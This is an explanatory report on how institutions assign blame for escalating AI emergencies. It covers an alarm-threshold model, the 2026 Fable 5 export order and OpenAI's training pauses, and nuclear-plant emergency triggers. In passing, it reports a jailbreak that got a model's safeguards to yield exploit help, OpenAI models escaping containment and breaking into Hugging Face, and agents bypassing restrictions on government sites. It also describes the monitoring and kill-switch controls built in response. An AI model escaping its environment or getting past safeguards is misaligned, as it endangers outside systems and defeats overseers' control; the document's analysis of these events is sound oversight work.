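# Institutional designs that reallocate blame for emergency escalation decisions

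## How blame shapes the decision to raise an alarm

In emergency management, escalation is the decision to move to a higher level of response. When the danger comes from artificial intelligence, that can mean anything from calling decision-makers together to halting an AI system. An official who escalates without a danger that justifies it has raised a false alarm and takes the blame for the disruption. If the danger is real and the official escalates too late or not at all, the error is a missed warning, and the official takes the blame for the disaster. Officials can foresee both kinds of blame, so the rules and customs that assign it also affect how early they act.

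Institutions can change those rules and customs. They can set triggers, which are observable conditions, fixed in advance, that require a specified step when they occur. They can give the decision to a group, shield officials who act in good faith from lawsuits and prosecution, or ask officials to record their evidence and reasons when they decide. Institutions in nuclear safety, public health, banking, civil protection, medicine and aviation have used such measures. For AI, the measures are appealing largely because they might encourage reversible escalation, meaning a step that officials can undo quickly and with little disruption if the danger turns out not to be real.

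Blame and legal liability are different, and an official can face either one without the other. The press, voters and superiors can blame an official without proving anything, and the official can lose an election, a promotion or a reputation as a result. Liability requires a court or regulator to find that someone broke a legal duty, and it leads to damages, a fine or a sentence. When Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor in early December 2026, no court could have held him liable for it, because the US Constitution protects what members say there. He still expected blame. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him as saying that "some people will call me an alarmist" and that he "would rather be safe than sorry."

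### The steps available in an AI emergency

The mildest step is to convene people who can act. On April 7, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted the banks to prepare for cyberattacks that Anthropic's new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and similar models might make possible, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting, so attending took little extra effort. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett made the same point when he defended the summons on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Hassett called Bessent's action "appropriate."

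A developer can also pause a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The pause delays the model and leaves expensive hardware idle, but no customer loses a service, and the run can resume from a saved copy.

Restricting access has wider effects, because people outside the company go without something they would otherwise have had. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes how Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. The company had found in internal tests that the model could discover hidden software flaws at a scale and speed beyond any existing tool or human effort, so it declined to release the model to the public and gave it to a small, vetted set of companies for defensive work.

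Withdrawing a model, as happened with two AI models in June 2026, takes away a service that people have already built into their work. Declaring a public emergency is a higher level of escalation, and can give a government legal powers it does not ordinarily have. As Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president can declare a national emergency in the United States, so Sanders's declaration had no legal force.

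The order is approximate, since a two-day withdrawal may do less damage than a six-month pause in training. The decision depends on how much damage a step would do if the danger turned out not to be real, which depends on how long the step lasts and how easily people can reverse it.

### The alarm threshold

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let F be what a false alarm costs the decision-maker and M what a missed warning costs, each measured against the right decision in the same circumstances. (So M counts only the harm that a timely escalation would have prevented. If escalating would not have helped, M is zero.)

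Escalating goes wrong when the danger is unreal, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Holding back goes wrong when the danger is real, so its expected cost is pM. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)F < pM

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and dividing by F + M gives p > F/(F + M). The right-hand side is the alarm threshold, the probability of danger above which the decision-maker escalates:

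**t = F / (F + M)**

Forecasters use the same formula to decide when to issue a warning. The worse a missed warning is relative to a false alarm, the lower the probability at which they should warn. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) applies the formula to an imaginary river town. If the river passes three metres, it floods a causeway and traffic backs up. The townspeople consider a missed warning about as bad as a false alarm, so forecasters should warn when the probability of this flood reaches 50%. Above four metres, the water closes the primary school, a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold drops to 25%. Above six metres, a third of the town is cut off, a miss is four times as bad, and the threshold is 20%.

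The threshold for acting therefore depends on the costs entered in the formula. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) makes this explicit for engineers deciding when to close a bridge. Because a collapse typically costs far more than diverted traffic, its method calls for action while the risk of failure is still fairly low. Assigning a higher cost to traffic delays raises the threshold, even if the condition of the bridge stays the same.

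Suppose two parties look at the same evidence and agree on p, but each mistake would harm them to different degrees. An official can order a brief, reversible restriction on an AI system. For society as a whole, a needless restriction does 1 unit of harm and a missed warning does 49. For the official, a needless restriction does 4 units of harm (angry companies, hostile headlines, a displeased minister) and a missed warning does 6, because the official personally bears only a small part of the disaster. The numbers are invented, and the official's units need not be the same size as society's, because only the ratio of F to M matters.

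| | F | M | Alarm threshold | Expected cost of escalating at p = 10% | Expected cost of holding back at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 49 | 2% | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Official | 4 | 6 | 40% | 3.6 | 0.6 |

At a 10% chance of danger, the restriction would benefit society a good deal, but ordering it would be against the official's own interests. The same conflict exists at any probability between 2% and 40%, even though everyone in the example is careful and well informed.

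Formal work on warnings can overlook this gap. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) model an intelligence analyst who must decide when to alert a senior decision-maker, and they apply the model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor. They assume that the two agree about the costs and leave disagreement to other studies. That assumption is reasonable in a tool meant to help a loyal analyst, but it removes the problem that redesigning blame is supposed to solve.

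A reckless alarm is an escalation made when the probability of danger is too low for society as a whole to gain from it, which in the example means below 2%. After the event, it is easily confused with a false alarm. An official who escalates at a 5% chance of danger will raise a false alarm nineteen times in twenty, but none of these alarms is reckless, because 5% is above the threshold. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* illustrates the confusion with a boy who announces a 5% chance of a wolf and villagers who conclude that he is an alarmist when no wolf appears. Whether they are right depends on the evidence available when he shouted, which cannot be inferred from a count of his false alarms.

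The threshold also depends on the step being considered. If a drastic measure would prevent the same harm but do society 21 units of damage when the danger was unreal, its threshold would be 21/70, or 30%. Evidence that easily justifies a meeting or a short restriction can be far too weak to justify declaring a national emergency.

The formula simplifies the choice to now or never, but a real official can often wait a day for better information. Blum and Paté-Cornell include that option in their model, in which the analyst compares an alert now with the value of further signals. Waiting can then be sensible even above the threshold, if the new information is likely to be good and the delay is harmless.

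### Four ways to change the official's decision

An institution that wants the official's threshold to be closer to 2% than 40% can lower F. Cutting F from 4 to 1 lowers the threshold to one in seven, about 14%. Reaching 2% by lowering F alone would require an F of about 0.12. Any further cut would make reckless alarms attractive, and at F = 0 the official would lose nothing by escalating on any suspicion. Legal protection reduces only the part of F that comes from the law. If fear of lawsuits accounts for 1 of the official's 4 units, complete immunity leaves F at 3 and the threshold at 33%.

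Raising M alone has the opposite weakness. With F still at 4, M would have to rise from 6 to 196, and there are limits to how severely an institution can punish one person. Lowering F while raising M is more practical. For example, F = 1 and M = 24 give a threshold of 4%. Reducing both in the same proportion has no effect, so if an institution halves the blame for both false alarms and missed warnings, the threshold stays at 40%.

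Another possibility is to remove the choice. When a trigger requires escalation, the official's F and M no longer affect the decision, and the threshold is the one intended by the people who wrote the trigger. It is hard for them to find an observable sign that appears when the probability of danger reaches about 2% and seldom appears before then. They may also face blame themselves.

Finally, an institution can base blame on an official's reasoning instead of the result. Suppose that reviewers penalise an official who escalated when the evidence put the danger below 2%, or who held back when the evidence put it above, and ignore what happened afterwards. The official then does best by adopting society's threshold, whatever the size of the penalty. This is process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision rather than for how things turned out, as they do under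 outcome accountability. On paper it looks like the neatest solution, because nobody has to get F and M exactly right. But reviewers must agree on society's threshold and find out what the official knew at the time, which is why written records matter.

### Research on blame avoidance

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians who think this way keep awkward matters off the agenda, look for scapegoats, pass decisions to somebody else or join whichever side is winning. If Weaver is right, the prospect of thanks for a correct alarm will not tempt the official in the example much.

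Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game* sorts methods of avoiding blame into three groups. Presentational strategies are attempts to influence how the public sees an event. Agency strategies move responsibility to other people or organisations. Policy strategies change procedures to leave less to individual discretion. According to a review published by the London School of Economics, Hood is careful not to explain everything by blame, since politicians and managers also seek credit.

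Committees and triggers both fit Hood's scheme, since a committee spreads responsibility and a trigger replaces discretion with a rule. This makes them awkward to recommend, because outsiders can't tell from the arrangement itself why it was adopted. A minister may send parole decisions to an expert commission because the commission judges better, or because it will take the blame when a released prisoner commits another crime.

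Later research distinguishes anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before anything has gone wrong, from reactive blame avoidance, which is the public fight afterwards. Most reorganisation of responsibility has to be anticipatory, because an official who first proposes a committee during a scandal will convince few people. A design meant to change behaviour in an emergency therefore has to be in place and familiar before the emergency begins.

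Accepting blame is sometimes a better defence than shifting it. In survey experiments described in *The Public Costs of Claiming and Deflecting Blame in Managing Crises* (2022), elected executives who accepted blame for a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because respondents thought better of their leadership. The finding concerns elected leaders and public opinion, so it may not help a civil servant whose career depends on one superior. But it suggests that officials have some control over F and M.

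### Two tests

A design that protects officials from blame does not necessarily protect anyone else. Each design should therefore be judged on whether it brings justified alarms earlier and whether it keeps reckless ones rare.

When evidence builds up over time, a lower threshold produces an earlier alarm. Say the estimated probability of danger starts at 2% and doubles every week. Society would want the restriction at once, but the official, waiting for 40%, orders it more than four weeks later. Whether that delay is fatal depends on how long the response takes to work. Blum and Paté-Cornell count even an accurate alert as a failure if it leaves less lead time than the response plan needs.

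Reckless alarms do harm beyond the disruption of the day. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, showed that the best threshold for a weather warning shifts when false alarms make people less willing to comply with the next one. This lost trust is part of society's F. If it doubled F from 1 to 2, society's threshold would rise from 2% to just under 4%. False alarms vary in how much they reduce trust. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond as well to the next warning. Over time, though, warnings for hazards with a high proportion of false alarms become less effective at getting people to act in advance.

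*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. A design that made officials quicker both to call meetings and to invoke those powers would pass the first test but do worse on the second.

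## Who was blamed when AI systems were halted in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two AI models offline. That summer and autumn another developer, OpenAI, stopped some of its own training without being ordered to. Critics attacked the government for how it acted. OpenAI drew a good deal of criticism for the failures that made it stop, but little for stopping.

### The order of June 12

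Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic made Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, generally available.

A week earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme by August 1 for reviewing the most advanced models before release. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Officials therefore had no review scheme in place when a problem arose three days after the release of Fable 5.

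The warning came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of their report.

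What happened next is partly in dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, presents this account alongside Anthropic's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

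At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone before midnight. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI.

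On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

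### What each side said about the danger

Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." In this account, officials had a specific warning from a credible source and tried persuasion first. Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes the warning more credible, because a shutdown would hurt Amazon's investment.

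Anthropic gave its account the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Several bills and drafts in Congress would now create such a process.

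Anthropic did not address the claim that it had refused a request to fix or withdraw the model, either in that statement or in its longer account of June 30. The claim matters for judging the officials because, if they had asked for a repair and Anthropic had refused, they had already tried a less drastic step than a ban.

### An order without a trigger or published reasons

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and there was no published rule on which findings about a model would lead to such a letter. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that Commerce had relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain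 countries, including Russia and China. Commerce did not explain which of those uses the models made possible, or why the ban also covered foreigners from all other countries.

The public learned of the order from Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official then confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter.

Officials can answer critics by citing a published trigger or by publishing their reasons. Lutnick could do neither in public, which left him exposed, and commentators looked for motives. The government's existing dispute with Anthropic suggested one. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the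 Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

Secrecy also partly protected the officials from blame, since outsiders could not test reasons they had not seen. The order's wording blurred responsibility further, because Lutnick had barred only foreign nationals but Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too. R Street argues that the company had no other way to comply. Each side could still blame the other for the worldwide shutdown, though it was Anthropic that apologised to customers.

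The quarrel with the Pentagon may also have affected the decision. An official who halts a company the administration already dislikes can expect less anger from colleagues if the alarm proves false. In the alarm-threshold formula, F is lower for an unpopular target, so the official will act on weaker evidence. No public evidence shows that Lutnick reasoned this way. But when officials have no fixed criteria, outsiders cannot rule it out, so even a justified order would be suspect.

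### What the critics objected to

Most outside criticism concerned how the decision was made. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible and the facts were murky. He did not say the government was wrong to worry, but he objected to a "standardless" letter that rested on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. The Cato Institute called the justifications questionable but based its case on the rule of law, arguing that people should know in advance which rules apply to them and that officials should act only where they have clear authority. Harvard Law Review doubted that letting a foreigner send questions to a model counts as an export. The company Legion Legaltech raised the same doubt in court on June 23.

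R Street criticized both the decision and the procedure. It argued that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and that finding one is not a national security crisis. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders said in an open letter that the ability in question was already available elsewhere. Officials blamed Anthropic for refusing to cooperate.

R Street and Cato both identify Lutnick as the sender of the letter but mainly criticize "the administration." Policy analysts evidently see responsibility for a decision of this size as extending beyond the person who issues it.

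If the critics meant what they wrote, the government could have made the same decision with much less blame by publishing its criteria beforehand and its reasons afterwards. The Atlantic Council concedes that the restriction might still have happened under its proposed rules, which would require a written finding, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and expiry after thirty days unless the government renewed the order with new evidence. The thirty-day limit would not have shortened this episode, which lasted nineteen days. The written finding would keep officials from acting on early warnings, because it would have to establish "broad, ongoing harm," which requires that the harm has already begun.

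### Whether it was a false alarm

Anthropic's argument is mostly about M, the harm from a missed warning. If attackers could get the same help from models that stayed online, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm, so M is close to zero and even near-certain misuse would not justify the shutdown. The government's case needs a large M, so it depends on the possibility that the jailbreak gave access to the underlying model's abilities, which no competitor's model could match.

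The tests Anthropic ran after the order support its side. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their opinion carries weight because their own department issued the order, although the public has it only through Anthropic. Such tests show that the Amazon researchers had demonstrated little, but they can't show what a determined attacker would have achieved next by the same route.

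Later events do not settle the question. If no attacker used the technique while Fable 5 was offline, that would not show whether the danger was real, and Anthropic had blocked the technique by the time the model returned. The lifting of the controls is also ambiguous. Officials can say that pressure produced the repair and commitments they wanted, but according to The Next Web, several news outlets saw a retreat under industry criticism and foreign competition. The Next Web also mentions anonymous reports that officials feared a China-linked group might exploit the jailbreak. If they had good evidence of that, the danger in June was greater than the public record suggests.

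On balance, the published evidence suggests a false alarm, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted its product back in service.

Even if it was a false alarm, it may not have been reckless. In the previous section's worked example, society's threshold was 2% for a brief restriction and 30% for a drastic one. Taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people, with no end date, is close to drastic. The order also took Mythos 5 from the companies using it for defence, although the Amazon report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. Without a contemporaneous record, in which officials write down their evidence and reasons when they decide, nobody outside government can tell whether they considered a smaller step.

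### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during an internal test of cyberattack skills, OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI suspended research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also disclosed a separate halt that month, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had not caught, so the company paused access and later restored it in limited form.

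The next escalation came before any harm. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI explained that a model at that level could devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any model at that level. The company therefore slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

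OpenAI gave the fullest explanation on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face break-in and the findings about Astra.

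Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI did not say in its August post who had ordered the pause, so outsiders could blame the company but not a particular person.

In the same post, OpenAI described a new rule for its staff. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An employee can therefore pause a run without proving that the danger was real, but anyone who wants to continue it must show that the alert was false.

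A second incident showed how much such a rule depends on a working shutdown system. On September 20 a model in training got past its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours, five times the limit in the August rule, until someone stopped it by hand.

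OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The public learned of the pause near the end of the first week, hours after the company disclosed other incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again as AI develops. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

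The pauses delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research," and it estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson said customers would not pay for this. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company also described the later pause as a competitive sacrifice.

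### The halt system that followed

OpenAI set out its revised controls on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its frontier models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system calls security staff and stops the job automatically.

Staff can also stop jobs through a central system, which OpenAI describes in *Control Room*. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) explains in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that the halt happens in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into a particular program. If Control Room breaks down, model output stops too. OpenAI has therefore chosen to accept some needless halts, and no employee is held responsible for them.

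Control Room shortens the delay between a decision and its effect, which was the problem on September 20. It helps less when a manager hesitates over an ambiguous sign, but it does make a mistaken halt less disruptive, since stopping one job for an hour disrupts far less work than stopping all frontier training for eleven days.

OpenAI also changed how it reports safety issues internally. Four days before the September escape, Fried and Sabin (2026) described the new process in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Under the company's disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The company investigates safeguard failures even when they cause no harm. Outsiders have reason to watch how quickly it shares the results, because according to TechSpot, Australian authorities learned only in September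 that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government health-statistics site in June.

### Blame for an order and blame for a pause

The June order took a service away from people who had no say in the decision and had good reason to complain. OpenAI's pauses mostly delayed its own work, so hardly anyone outside the company had reason to object to the pauses themselves.

Reporters criticised the failures that led to the halts. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, stressed that the security improvements after the Hugging Face break-in had been insufficient, and TechSpot put the failed kill switch in its headline. When Altman discussed a joint slowdown with rival developers in September, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, also raised the question of motive, pointing out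 that OpenAI was short of computing power.

A company that announces a pause after an incident therefore draws attention to its own failure, which gives its managers a reason to pause quietly or not at all. A developer that stops alone can also lose ground to its competitors. Developers that try to stop together risk antitrust suits, like the one over the industry's calls for a slowdown. Protecting managers from personal blame would not remove any of these problems.

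The Astra decision avoided much of the difficulty because OpenAI had published the Critical threshold in advance and treated being unable to rule out that level as enough reason to slow down. Its managers did not have to claim that Astra was dangerous or wait for the model to do damage. Lutnick had no comparable rule. But OpenAI had written its own threshold and could revise it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that within two weeks the company was rewriting its safety rules.

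## Triggers fixed in advance: how they work and fail

OpenAI's Critical threshold, which led the company to slow work on Astra, is an example of a trigger. With a trigger, other people have already decided how much evidence is enough, usually in calmer conditions, and the official only has to check whether that much exists. Without one, the official has to do both.

Triggers are common in other fields. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) point out in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that almost every important choice in an epidemic needs a trigger, from issuing an alert to releasing money or sending staff, but that public health has no established standards for designing them.

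### Four kinds of trigger

A notification trigger tells someone in authority that a condition has occurred but leaves them free to do nothing. A mandatory trigger requires a named person to take a stated step, while an automatic trigger carries out the step without waiting for anyone. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its staff is a mandatory trigger, and its newer system for stopping jobs that reach the internet is an automatic one.

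A judgment trigger lets or requires a named person to escalate on their own assessment when no listed condition has occurred. That person has no reading or count to check, so the rules fix in advance only who may act and what they may do.

A notification proves that the official knew, which makes a later disaster look worse but offers no excuse for a false alarm. In the worked example from the first section, the official's F is 4 and M is 6, so the threshold is 40%. If a notification doubles M to 12 and leaves F unchanged, the threshold falls to 25%. An automatic trigger removes the official's incentives from the decision, although somebody still has to choose where to set it and whether to switch it off.

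### How a mandatory trigger shifts blame

Suppose a mandatory trigger fires, meaning that its condition occurs. An official who obeys it can tell angry companies that the rule left no choice, so F falls from 4 to 1. An official who ignores it before a disaster has disobeyed a written instruction, which is easy to prove, so M rises from 6 to 36. The alarm threshold becomes 1/(1 + 36), or about 3%, which is close to society's 2%. At a 10% chance of danger, escalating is now the cheaper choice for the official, with an expected cost of 0.9 against 3.6 for holding back. (The new values of F and M are as invented as the old ones.)

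Companies that suffer a needless restriction will still blame somebody, most likely the people who wrote the rule. Those people are less exposed to blame than an official who decides case by case, because they chose a general condition, probably after consulting the industry, and did not single out one company. But they know that a trigger that fires often will make them look alarmist, which gives them a reason to set the threshold too high.

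They also force a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose officials check for a particular sign of danger on 100,000 occasions, 100 of which are dangerous. The sign appears on 90 of the dangerous occasions and on 5% of the harmless ones (4,995). When it appears, the probability of danger is therefore 90/5,085, or about 1.8%. That is below society's threshold, so a trigger based on this sign would require reckless alarms. A stricter version of the sign might appear on 60 of the dangerous occasions and only 1% of the harmless ones (999). The probability of danger would then be 60/1,059, or about 5.7%, which is enough to justify a brief restriction. But the trigger would miss 40 of the 100 real dangers, up from 10.

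In those 40 cases, a trigger can be worse than no trigger. When nothing on the list has happened, an official who escalates seems to be departing from the rule, and one who does nothing can claim to have followed it. If that raises F to 6 and lowers M to 4, the official escalates only when the chance of danger reaches 60%, instead of 40%.

### Emergency action levels at US nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have long used mandatory triggers. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its emergency planning rules, and each plant now has a list of emergency action levels. The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* defines these as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for placing the plant in one of four emergency classes. A typical action level is a fire that crews have not put out within 15 minutes of detecting it.

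The lowest class is an Unusual Event, which does not threaten the public but needs closer attention. An Alert does not threaten the public either, but staff go to the emergency centres as a precaution. In a Site Area Emergency, the plant has lost, or probably will lose, functions it needs to control the event. A General Emergency threatens public safety and will probably lead to measures such as evacuation. *Emergency Action Level*, a public guide from Arizona, calls this a graded response. The grading keeps F low at the bottom of the scale, because staff can go home if an Alert turns out to be unnecessary.

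Since the end of 2011, the NRC has required every plant to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes. According to the NRC's *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2011), the clock starts when an alarm, reading or report first reaches someone qualified to assess it, so operators have to complete any check for a faulty instrument within the 15 minutes. For the few action levels that depend on a laboratory analysis or a dose calculation, the clock starts when the result arrives.

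Operators must declare promptly once they recognise that a condition on the list has occurred, though they can go on working on the fault. They may not use the 15 minutes as a grace period to repair the fault and avoid declaring. Without this rule, a manager who feared embarrassment could delay for 14 minutes in the hope that the problem would go away.

The industry asked for a looser limit for Unusual Events, since they matter least to the public. The NRC refused because nobody knows which class an event belongs to until someone has classified it.

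Under the rule, a late declaration can still comply if the manager was busy with another action immediately needed to protect the public and the plant could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the delay. The delay must also not have significantly affected public protection or denied state and local authorities the chance to act. These conditions cover the reasons for the delay as well as its consequences, so the NRC judges the manager partly on process.

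Most plants adapt their lists from a model written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. NEI tells plants to stay as close to the model as their design allows and promises that doing so will give them "clearly defined and readily observable" action levels. The model also contains a judgment trigger for each of the four emergency classes. Under this trigger, the emergency director, who is the shift manager until someone more senior takes over, can declare an emergency when no listed condition has occurred but the situation fits the general description of a class. For example, the description of a Site Area Emergency still applies if safety functions fail in a way nobody foresaw.

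### How the regulator grades mistakes

The NRC grades a plant's emergency mistakes by colour. Green means very low safety significance, and White, Yellow and Red mark increasing significance. The NRC uses the colours to help decide how closely to supervise the plant afterwards. It issues the findings against the company that holds the licence, which then decides how much blame to pass on to the shift manager.

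A new edition of the scale took effect on May 18, 2026. Under the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), a plant that declares a higher class than conditions justify in a real emergency receives at least a Green finding. The finding may be White if public officials responded with steps such as sheltering people or closing schools early, and Yellow if they evacuated the public. Before going above Green, inspectors must consult headquarters and consider any mitigating factors.

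If the plant declares too low a class, or none, the grade depends on the class it should have declared. In the 2015 edition, the NRC graded a missed General Emergency as Red, and its *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2003) used the same colours. The table shows those colours alongside the 2026 grades for over-classification.

| Mistake in a real emergency | Grade |
|---|---|
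| Failing to declare a General Emergency | Red |
| Failing to declare a Site Area Emergency | Yellow |
| Failing to declare an Alert | White |
| Failing to declare an Unusual Event | Green |
| Over-classification followed by evacuation | Up to Yellow |
| Over-classification followed by sheltering or early school closures | Up to White |
| Over-classification with no protective steps for the public | Green |

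For the serious classes, the scale favours declaring. A plant risks a Yellow at worst for wrongly declaring a General Emergency, but a Red for wrongly failing to declare one. The advantage of declaring is larger for a Site Area Emergency if a false declaration causes no action outside the plant, because the false declaration is then a Green and the missed one a Yellow. For an Unusual Event both mistakes are Green, so the scale gives the plant no reason to prefer one over the other.

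The NRC has good reason to count over-classification as a mistake, because it can lead to evacuations that put people at risk when there is no radiation to escape. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains that staff tied the grade to the protective steps that followed because of this added risk.

This makes the grade depend partly on luck. Shift managers at two plants could misread their instruments in the same way and wrongly declare a General Emergency. If one county waits for more information and the other evacuates, the first plant gets a Green and the second may get a Yellow. The NRC softens this with an exception for a public response that was clearly out of proportion, such as evacuating the area on news of an Alert. Still, this is outcome accountability, applied to something the shift manager does not control.

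Another part of the scale shifts blame from the emergency declaration to the mistaken diagnosis behind it. In the NRC's example, a shift crew trusts a false signal of a broken steam line although every other instrument contradicts it, and the manager declares an Alert. The declaration would have been correct if the diagnosis had been, so inspectors should fault the diagnosis, if it merits a finding in its own right, and not the declaration. A manager who knows this has less reason to hesitate once the crew has reported a condition on the list.

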